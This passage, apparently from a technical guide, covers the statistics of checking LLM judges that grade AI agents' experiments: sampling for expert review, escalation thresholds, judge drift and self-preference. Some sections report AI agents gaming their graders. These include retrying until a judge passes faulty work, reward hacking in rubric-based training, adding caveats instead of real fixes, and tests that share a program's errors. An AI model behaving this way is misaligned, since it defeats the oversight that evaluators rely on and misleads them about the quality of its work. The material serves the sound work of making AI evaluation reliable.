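For some combinations of judge and models, the judge's uncorrected intervals never contained the true preference rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The corrected intervals were much more reliable, but not necessarily better than intervals computed without the judge. A standard 90% interval based on only the 41 to 49 votes would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges seem to have added nothing here, which is unsurprising given their low J (0.14 to 0.46).

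Arawjo studied a different error, in which a test finds a difference between two groups when none exists. In simulations with biased judges, tests on uncorrected scores often made this error even when the judge and the humans agreed closely. In one scenario with pass-or-fail grades and a kappa of 0.81, the test found a false difference 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For scores on a scale, the risk was highest when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant. PPI brought the rate of false findings back to about 5%.

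Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per group and a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which each human grade counts for about 1.5. If ρ² is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.37, just short of the target. For pass-or-fail grades, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, which many evaluators would consider good enough to let the judge replace human graders.

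PPI also helped Amazon choose between three versions of an online shop's search engine, as *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) reports. People spent two hours grading the results of 100 searches, and a language model graded the results of about 8,400 more. The model's scores were too high for all three versions and did not distinguish between them. A live trial with customers confirmed the ranking given by the corrected scores, and daily sales were about 4% higher with the best version.

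A test on public data gives a better idea of the saving. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that adding judge grades to 30 human-graded searches cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points. By the formulas above, this is the precision expected from about 48 human-graded searches alone. The original paper gives a standard error of 3.45 with 300 judged searches and 3.67 with 3,000. For 60,000, it gives 3.50 in one place and 4.45 in another. With either figure, judging thousands more searches had no clear benefit over judging 300.

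### Using only bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator may know a judge's error rates only approximately. Suppose earlier tests suggest a sensitivity between 80% and 90% and a specificity between 75% and 85%. Under the Rogan-Gladen formula, a reported pass rate of 39.5% could then correspond to a true rate from 22% to 38%, before allowing for chance. This range is enough to show that the judge's figure is too high and that most submissions fail, but it is too wide to compare two similar agents.

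*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds like these with an expert sample. The method searches for the pass rate and the two error rates that best explain all the grades together, using only error rates within their bounds. The bounds are useful when there are few expert grades, because the best-fitting error rates can otherwise be implausible.

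The bounds can come from outside knowledge, but Shen and colleagues calculate them from the expert sample. They use 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% probability of containing the true rate given the sample. If the judge passed 26 of the 30 submissions that experts passed and failed 56 of the 70 that experts failed, the bounds would be roughly 77% to 91% for sensitivity and 74% to 85% for specificity. The bounds narrow as experts grade more work.

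Each true rate will fall outside its 75% interval fairly often, which can bias the final estimate. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in return for less random variation, so the halving limit, which covers only unbiased methods, does not apply. Their method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all items alike. A version with separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced this error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

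These gains are modest. Even a 30% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by only 16%, from 3.7 points to about 3.1 in the example. A biased method also makes it harder to give a trustworthy confidence interval, so it suits internal decisions better than a published claim that an agent meets a fixed standard.

### Criteria from one submission are not independent

The formulas so far assume that expert grades are independent. That is reasonable when each submission gets one overall verdict, but a rubric produces many grades for the same submission, and one mistake by the agent or the judge can affect a dozen of them. An expert who grades ten criteria in each of ten submissions therefore learns less about the batch than one who grades a single criterion in each of 100.

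The usual adjustment is the design effect,

1 + (k − 1) × r

where k is the number of criteria per submission and r is the correlation between grades from the same submission. Dividing the number of grades by it gives the equivalent number of independent grades. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out that with k = 10 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The expert's 100 grades are then worth about 53, and the standard error of the experts' pass rate rises from 4.6 to 6.3 points.

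Longer rubrics make this worse. PaperBench averages 416 criteria per paper. If r were 0.1, the design effect would be 42.5, and one fully graded submission would give about as much information as ten independent grades. Adding more criteria could not raise that number above 1/r, which is ten here.

The correlation has to be estimated from data because it varies greatly. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but with so many questions this still gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair, whose difference was concentrated in a few subjects, the design effect was 31.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation had almost no effect in Chatbot Arena, where people seldom submit the same prompt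 twice. Rubrics are much more like the 14-subject test than like Chatbot Arena.

Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by treating the submission as the unit of analysis. For each submission in the sample, they use the rubric's weights to calculate total scores for the expert and the judge, then apply PPI++ to those totals. The standard error comes from the variation between submissions, so correlated criteria no longer make it too small. Divekar and Majumder's search study works the same way. People graded individual products, but the correction used one score per search.

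The same care applies if many submissions attempt the same task, as with the replications of five papers used to test PaperBench's judge. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that statistical methods that allow for clusters underestimate standard errors when there are few clusters, and some benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. An evaluator with five papers should therefore add papers before asking the experts to grade more replications of the same ones.

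## Choosing which submissions the experts review

The corrections in the previous section use a random sample of submissions, but random sampling is a slow way to catch faulty experiments. If few submissions are faulty, the experts will spend most of their time reading sound ones. An evaluator who wants to keep faulty results out of circulation would rather send the experts the submissions that an automated check has flagged. For example, PaperBench manually reviewed runs that a monitor had flagged for using forbidden web pages.

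Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between estimating a rate and filtering outputs. The same distinction applies to expert review, where estimating how good an agent is requires a different sample of submissions than finding its faulty ones.

Suppose an automated judge checks 1,000 submissions for one fault, that the agent chose a setting using the test data, and flags 200 of them. The fault is present in 60% of the flagged submissions and 4% of the unflagged ones, or 152 in total. The evaluator has enough resources for 100 expert reviews.

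| Flagged submissions reviewed | Unflagged submissions reviewed | Faulty submissions found, on average | Standard error of the estimated fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |
| 90 | 10 | 54 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 50 | 32 | 2.6 points |
| 38 | 62 | 25 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 80 | 15 | 2.8 points |
| About 20, by chance | About 80, by chance | 15 | 3.6 points |

The last row is a simple random sample of the whole batch. Reviewing only flagged work finds four times as many faults as that sample, but the experts learn nothing about the other 800 submissions. An even split is a good compromise here because it finds twice as many faults as the random sample and gives a more precise estimate.

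### Weighting an uneven sample

Suppose the evaluator chooses the even split, and the experts find the fault in 30 of the 50 flagged submissions and 2 of the 50 unflagged ones. The fault appears in 32% of the sample, but this overestimates the rate in the whole batch because flagged submissions make up half the sample and only a fifth of the batch.

The remedy is to divide each expert grade by the probability that the experts would review that submission. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this inverse-probability weighting to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Each flagged submission had a 50 in 200 chance of review, so it stands for four submissions. Each unflagged one had a 50 in 800 chance, so it stands for 16. The estimate is

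(30 × 4 + 2 × 16) / 1,000 = 15.2%

This is a stratified sample, in which the evaluator divides the batch into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If a stratum makes up a share W of the batch and the experts find a fault rate p in n reviews, it adds W² × p(1 − p)/n to the variance. The standard error is therefore

√(0.2² × 0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.8² × 0.04 × 0.96/50) = 2.6 points

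A simple random sample of 100 submissions would have a standard error of √(0.152 × 0.848/100), or 3.6 points. Matching the stratified sample's standard error would take about 189 randomly chosen reviews. (Accounting for the finite size of the batch would lower all these figures slightly.) Stratifying helps partly because it fixes the number of flagged submissions in the sample. A simple random sample might include 14 or 27 of them, and the estimate would move with that number.

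Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's grades to correct the estimate after the expert review, removes much the same chance variation. With a simple random sample and the best weight for the judge's grades, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, the same as for reviewing 20 flagged and 80 unflagged submissions. But the ordinary correction needs a random sample. If the experts reviewed only flagged submissions and found 60% of them faulty, the judge would have overstated the fault rate in that sample by 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from the judge's overall flag rate of 20% would give an impossible fault rate of −20%.

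Besides flagged and unflagged work, the strata could be fields of science, agents or ranges of the judge's score, as long as the evaluator defines them before drawing the sample. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies a separate correction in each stratum, with its own weight for the judge's scores. This helps most when the judge's accuracy differs between strata. For example, a judge might be reliable on short training scripts and poor on microscope images, and a single weight would then give the judge too little influence on the scripts and too much on the images.

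In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much these methods help, using four sets of existing human grades. They hid the grades, let each method request some of them, and compared its estimate with the average of them all. Their reference method sorted the items into ten bins by the judge's score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and combined the bins' average human grades without further correction. When the methods could request a quarter of the grades, adding the best fixed correction to the reference method lowered the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

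Reviewing some bins more heavily than others helped more in some cases but made the estimate worse in others. It got worse because too few reviews went to bins where the judge was confident but the human grades varied. An evaluator with no past data on a judge should therefore start with proportional sampling, and shift reviews towards flagged work mainly to find more faults.

The evaluator has to record each submission's chance of review when drawing the sample, since that chance is hard to reconstruct later. The experts should receive flagged and unflagged submissions in random order, without the judge's verdicts. Otherwise they may look harder for faults in the flagged ones.

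### Reviewing more where the judge is likely to err

Active sampling gives every submission its own chance of review. In Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*, the estimate is the average over all submissions of

judge's grade + (expert's grade − judge's grade) / probability of review

where the second term is zero for submissions that the experts don't review. The estimate is unbiased for any probabilities above zero. If they are all equal, it is the same as prediction-powered inference.

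Zrnic and Candès prove that the variance is lowest when the chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error (the square root of its expected squared error). In the invented batch, the judge is wrong about 40% of flagged submissions and 4% of unflagged ones. Because it errs ten times as often on flagged submissions, the best review rate for them is √10, or about 3.2, times the rate for unflagged ones. With 100 reviews, experts would review about 44 flagged submissions and 56 unflagged ones.

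The evaluator has to guess the judge's error on each submission, usually from the judge's confidence. For pass-or-fail grades, Zrnic and Candès score the judge's uncertainty as twice the probability it gives to the less likely grade. A submission scores 1 if the judge gives it a 50% probability of being sound, and 0.02 if the judge gives it 99%.

The danger is that a judge may be confident but wrong. Suppose the experts can review 10% of the batch and the average uncertainty score is 0.2. A submission that scores 0.02 then has a 1% chance of review. If it is faulty and the experts review it, it counts as 100 submissions and raises the estimated fault rate for the batch of 1,000 by 10 points. If they don't review it, the estimate is slightly too low. The method is still right on average, but any single estimate can be far off.

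Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the active rule with a uniform one. If each rule accounts for half of the reviews, the same submission has a 5.5% chance of being reviewed (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%), and finding the fault raises the estimate by only 1.8 points. No submission's chance of review falls below 5%, however sure the judge is.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, by Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), refines the rule. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the experts review every case, and below it the chance of review falls with the uncertainty but never reaches zero. In a test on Chatbot Arena comparisons, the method needed about 40% of the usual budget to bring the typical error down to five points. However, the "expert" in that test was a larger language model, and the researchers had trained the judge, a smaller model, to predict its verdicts, so the two matched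 more closely than most judges and experts will on scientific work.

On a second dataset, in which people had graded whether a document supported an answer, active sampling did only slightly better than reviewing cases at random and correcting with the judge's grades, because the judge's stated uncertainty hardly varied. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better, so the main limitation was how poorly the stated uncertainty predicted those errors. Pass-or-fail grades also limit the gain. Active sampling has few errors to target if the judge is nearly always right, and no reason to favor some cases over others if the judge is equally likely to err on all of them.

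Liu, Zou and colleagues compared a newer active method, RobustASI, with simpler methods on the grades of 19 question-answering systems. RobustASI beat random review with the same pilot sample for 18 of the systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score bins for only four. Some of the apparent benefit of active sampling in other studies may also come from comparing it with a weak method. Liu, Zou and colleagues also tried using a pilot sample to decide how to allocate later reviews. The best version lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time.

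### Escalating when judges are unsure or disagree

Escalation rules are meant to find faults. The simplest sends a case to an expert if the judge's confidence is below some threshold. Another sends it if judges disagree.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, used disagreement between judge models to sort 249 failed runs. Agents had written programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate, and the programs had failed an independent test. Three judge models from different companies labelled what was wrong with the agents' own testing, choosing any that applied from six categories. In 104 cases all three chose exactly the same labels, which the researchers kept as final. They sent the other 145 cases to a fourth model.

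Experts doing the fourth model's job would have had to read 58% of the runs. The rule escalated so many because it required identical answers to what were in effect six yes-or-no questions. A rule that compared only one overall verdict, or that ignored disagreements over minor labels, would escalate fewer cases.

Unanimous judges can still be wrong. Hamdi and colleagues warn that their procedure may have misclassified some cases, and they report no human check of the 104 unanimous ones. In 71 of their 249 runs, the agent's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its program. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the results its tests expected. The tests passed, but the program failed four of five independent checks. Similarly, judges that misunderstand a method in the same way will agree, and a rule that sends only disagreements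 to experts will never send them the case. Experts could have estimated how often the unanimous judges were wrong by reviewing a random 30 or 40 of those cases.

Evaluators can escalate disputed submissions to experts and still estimate the overall fault rate if they weight each reviewed submission by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed. Suppose judges disagree on 60 of 1,000 submissions, and experts review all 60 and find 27 faulty. They also review a random 47 of the other 940 and find two faulty. Each of the 60 was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. Each of the 47 had a 1 in 20 chance, so it counts 20 times. The estimated fault rate is (27 + 2 × 20)/1,000, or 6.7%, and the judges agreed on 40 of the estimated 67 faulty submissions.

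### A threshold with a guarantee

Setting a confidence threshold of 90% doesn't guarantee that the judge is right 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that GPT-4's confidence in its choice between two chatbot answers differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. They reduced the gap to 9.5 points with "simulated annotators". The model is given examples of several people's past choices, predicts what each person would choose, and averages the predictions. Its confidence is low when the predictions disagree.

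Better confidence scores still don't tell the evaluator where to put the threshold, so Jung and colleagues set it from human grades. The evaluator chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a tolerated chance of being misled by the sample, δ. The method then finds a threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

People first grade a calibration set, usually 500 cases in these experiments. The evaluator starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. An exact binomial formula uses this count to give an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is no higher than α, the evaluator lowers the threshold slightly and tests again. This continues until a threshold fails, and the evaluator then uses the last one that passed.

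Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At one threshold, the judge is confident about 200 cases and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound is just under 9%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge is confident about 260 cases and disagrees on 21, or 8.1%. This threshold fails because the upper bound is nearly 11%. Without the margin between the observed rate and the upper bound, a lucky calibration set could easily produce a threshold that is too low.

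Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test sets. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 90% met the target in 42% of the divisions. The calibrated method met it in 90.8%, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% at δ = 10%, but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the summaries. It tried two cheaper models first and used GPT-4 only when neither was confident enough. In scientific grading, experts would review the cases that no model is confident enough to grade.

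The experts have to review more when the target is stricter. The next table gives the results for chatbot answers when the calibration and test sets came from different chatbots.

| Target agreement with people | Cases the judges decided | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

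### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are random draws from the same population. A related technique in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) relies on the slightly weaker assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Neither condition holds if the evaluator calibrates on submissions that reached the experts through escalation, because those are harder than the rest. The table shows that the method still worked after a switch to unfamiliar chatbots, but the chatbots were all answering the same sort of user questions. A move from machine-learning experiments to protein design would be a much bigger change.

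Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. If a judge is wrong most often when it is most confident, the first thresholds fail and the judge decides nothing, which is safe but saves no expert time.

The most serious gap for grading experiments is that the guarantee covers all accepted verdicts together. If 5% of submissions are faulty, a judge that confidently passes everything can satisfy a 90% target. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee on the overall error rate among accepted judgments.

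An evaluator can guard better against passing faulty work by calibrating the "sound" verdicts separately and setting a stricter target for them, but this takes many more expert grades. To guarantee with 90% confidence that at most 1% of confidently passed work is faulty, the experts would have to review at least 230 such submissions and find no fault in any of them.

The guarantee is also about agreement with people, so it is only as good as their judgment. Where several people had graded a case, Jung and colleagues measured agreement against the majority choice. A judge would be unable to meet a 90% target on most pairs of research reports like those in *The Alien Space of Science*, and would have to leave them to experts, who often disagree about them too. Jung and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the judges decided,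 and 82% on cases the judges declined. One expert's grade is therefore less reliable on an escalated case than on an ordinary one, and important cases deserve a second expert.

Their experiments all involved choosing between two texts. The binomial bound only needs verdicts that are either right or wrong, so it should also work for a pass-or-fail criterion in a rubric. Scores with several levels are harder. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two options by first narrowing the options and then deciding whether to pick one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which leaves fewer undecided. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and the paper leaves graded and subjective judgments to future work.

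### How much unflagged work to review

Under any escalation rule, experts who see only flagged submissions can calculate what share of the flags are correct (often a low share), but they can't calculate how many faults the judge misses.

In the batch with 200 flags, the experts found two faults in 50 unflagged submissions. The best estimate is that the judge caught 120 faults and missed 32, a sensitivity of 79%. But two faults in 50 submissions are weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate in unflagged work runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, or about 4 to 110 missed faults. If the flagged work contains 120 faults, the judge's sensitivity could be between 52% and 97%. Although the unflagged stratum has a low fault rate, it contributes 72% of the variance in the overall estimate because it holds four fifths of the batch.

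Finding nothing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the true fault rate is r, the chance that n random reviews include no faulty submission is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the reviews leave plausible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If experts find no faults in 100 reviews, r is 2.95%, so as many as 24 of the 800 unflagged submissions could still be faulty. Dividing three by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation of r.

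The same formula gives the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one faulty submission.

| Share of submissions with the fault | Random reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

These numbers hold only if experts recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only 80% of the time, they would catch a 2% fault in just 1.6% of reviews, and the number of reviews needed would rise from 149 to 186. Finding one example is also not enough to estimate how common the fault is. In 149 reviews, experts would find an average of three cases of a 2% fault, too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 4%.

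An evaluator can sometimes reduce the number of reviews needed by sampling from a smaller group. If the fault can occur only in submissions that tune a setting, and code can identify those submissions, the experts can draw their random sample from them alone. If a fifth of submissions tune a setting, a fault in 2% of the whole batch affects 10% of that group, and 29 reviews are enough instead of 149.

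Otherwise, the reviews have to accumulate over time. A team that can do 30 random reviews of unflagged work a week will take five weeks to reach 149, and the calculation holds only if the agent's fault rate and the judge's behaviour stay the same throughout.

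## When a tested judge stops being reliable

Expert review of a sample measures a judge's error rates on one batch of work. Those rates can later change if the agents change or a company updates the judge model, and the change can go unnoticed because the judge keeps returning grades in the same form. The rates can also be wrong for a particular agent that shares the judge's blind spots, or for one that developers have selected or trained to score well with the judge.

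### A gap between two equal agents

Suppose two agents, A and B, each succeed in 30% of their experiments, and the judge passes 85% of the sound work from either one. It correctly fails 80% of A's faulty work and 90% of B's. Perhaps B's faulty runs tend to crash and leave obvious traces in the log, while A's finish normally and end in a tidy report. The judge's pass rates will be

A: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 39.5%

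B: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 32.5%

Agent A looks seven points better, although the agents are equally good. With 1,000 submissions from each, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 2.8 to 11.2 points, so the gap would be statistically significant under a standard test.

The same difference in specificity can hide a real difference in the agents' success rates. If B succeeded 39.3% of the time, the judge would pass 39.5% of each agent's work, and the agents would look equal.

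Statistical correction helps only if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates separately for each agent. If the evaluator applies the error rates measured on A to both agents, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 30% for A and (0.325 + 0.80 − 1)/0.65, or 19.2%, for B. This widens the false gap from 7 points to almost 11.

Fiedler found a real case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (Youden's J of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38). Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the false deficit to 33 points. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma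 ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap.

On mathematics questions the two models were almost tied, and J did not differ significantly between them. The judge's scores still put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 8.9 points. Failing to find a difference in the error rates is therefore not enough reason to use the same rates for both models.

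One cause of such differences is that a judge tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they agreed with it. The paper recommends checking every pairing of model and judge against known answers.

The work can also change while the agent and judge stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when an unchanged judge agrees less with human graders as new kinds of cases arrive. If the plant laboratory's agent moved from comparing training techniques to designing new networks, the judge would face faults that no expert had tested it on.

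Comparisons also get harder as agents become more alike. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the preference changed. The judges were inconsistent about three times as often when one model had written all the answers as when the answers came from six models of different strengths. Even the best judges were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the harder cases. People did no better, with inconsistent preferences on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Comparing an agent with its next version is probably closer to the single-model comparisons, so a judge that reliably separated last year's good and bad agents may fail to rank this year's.

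### A new version of the judge

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon gave five agent-written papers an average score of 5.4 out of 10, and Muse Wonder gave the same papers 4.1. An evaluator who switched from Gemini to Muse partway through a project would see scores drop by 1.3 points even if the quality of the research stayed the same.

Two versions of the same model can also disagree. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available models score a fixed pool of machine-learning proposals. They measured the average shift in scores, in standard deviations (SD), and how much of the top 30% changed, which would affect a laboratory that used the scores to choose which proposals to pursue.

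| Change of judge | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

Some of this turnover is noise, since rescoring the proposals with the same version also changes the selection. The new versions added 12 points of turnover beyond this noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

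A new version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same kind of proposals, while Qwen's new version was more lenient. Evaluators therefore have to measure the direction of the change for each new version.

The most important change may also not show up in the average score. Gemma's average hardly moved, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, so adding a constant to the new scores would not restore the old ones.

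Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Only the final score had become uninformative, so spot-checking the comments would not have revealed the problem. The same version's scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones. An evaluator therefore has to test a new judge on the kind of work it will grade.

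### Self-preference and shared mistakes

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers written by itself or a related model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote each one. Judges placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families placed the same answers. When the researchers removed the rubric, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

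Both groups ranked the same answers. This matters because a judge that gives its own model family high scores may be biased or may be right about the quality of the answers, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that naive comparisons mix the two explanations.

Self-preference is common but not universal. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in two weaker Claude models. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human grades to control for quality and found that none of the three model families it tested favored answers from its own family.

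Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions, and less of it concerns research. *PaperOrchestra* (2026) had 11 AI researchers compare versions of 40 papers. Their preferences correlated with GPT-5's at 0.65 on overall quality and less strongly on literature reviews, a difference the study attributes to self-bias. For code, Dong's comparison of auditors from two companies does not settle whether self-bias occurs, because the auditors also differed in how readily they objected.

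Shared mistakes are harder to avoid than self-preference because judges from different companies make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. These figures may differ when judges grade experiments.

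Using another type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate class of automated judge. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence.

Expert review of a sample can measure how often the judge misses mistakes it shares with an agent, but only for the agent in that sample. If the next agent is built on the same model as the judge, the judge may accept more of its faults than the sample suggested. If another language model supplied the reference labels, the measured error rates would omit mistakes that the judge and that model both make.

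### Agents fitted to the judge

An agent can exploit a judge's errors without any training. Suppose agent A can consult the judge and repeats each experiment until the judge passes it. If the judge's mistakes on different attempts are independent, 0.255/0.395, or 65%, of the submitted work will be sound. This is an improvement on 30%, but the judge passes every submission.

The agent submits a faulty experiment only after the judge has wrongly passed it, so the judge's specificity on submitted experiments is zero. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with the old error rates would give an impossible success rate of 123%.

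Training can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for outputs that score well, and the score can come from an LLM judge with a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on medical and science questions. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

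| Training judge | Subject | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% at first, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The stronger training judge made far fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Both judges accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for claims that an answer only implied. Because the panel consisted of language models, the rejection rates measure disagreement with better judges, not with experts.

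A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the same study, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's, even when the stronger judge was used for training. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate and less concise. A rubric for experiments that rewards reports for mentioning controls, ablations and limitations could produce the same result.

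Developers have found ways to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores rose together and then diverged. Its remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% to 50% of the criteria, so that the model can't optimize for a fixed list. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained models with several judges. Averaging the judges' scores worked no better than using the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and dropping outputs on which the judges disagreed worked better.

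Training against a judge can also produce work that experts prefer. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the untrained model judged the plans using rubrics drawn from published papers. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. The team had to cap the length of the plans because training made them much longer in early experiments. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would lead to better experiments.

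*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, September 2026) compared a judge's scores with a professional's after using the judge to guide revisions. Agents turned scientific reports into patent applications, which the judge scored from 1 to 10 on five qualities. An agent on a low reasoning setting then revised its drafts in response to the judge's criticisms, and by the fourth round its average score had risen from 5.43 to 6.71. Agents that revised without seeing the criticisms reached 6.33, so most of the gain came from revision itself.

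A patent attorney separately scored 22 of the drafts. The judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher, more than the whole gain from revision. A constant difference would cancel out when comparing early and late drafts. The correlations between the judge's and the attorney's scores are more worrying. They were 0.83 for the figures and 0.62 for the technical disclosure, but only 0.21 for readiness to file, 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims and 0.04 for resistance to challenges from the patent office. A higher score from the judge on any of the last three is almost no evidence that the attorney would prefer the draft.

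The study doesn't report the attorney's ratings for each round, so it doesn't show whether they rose, fell or stayed the same as the judge's scores went up. Because it used only one attorney, it also can't show how much two professionals would disagree.

Only part of this carries over to experiments. The attorney judged the patent application by reading it, but an experiment also has code and data, which programmatic checks can test however the agent words its report. An agent revising an experiment can still improve what the judge notices most easily. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, answered AI reviews with caveats instead of better experiments. Such revisions could raise a judge's score without strengthening the evidence. To find out whether they do, evaluators would need experts to grade the same experiments before and after revision, without knowing which version was which.

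LLM reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that fixed tests can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt.

### Retesting the judge

A fixed set of expert-graded cases is the best way to detect changes in the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regrade such cases at regular intervals and compares its grades with the original human grades. Since the human grades and the cases stay the same, a change in the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades points to a change in the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch of the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

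The evaluator also needs a statistical test designed for repeated use. A common approach is to run an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new grade, but each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

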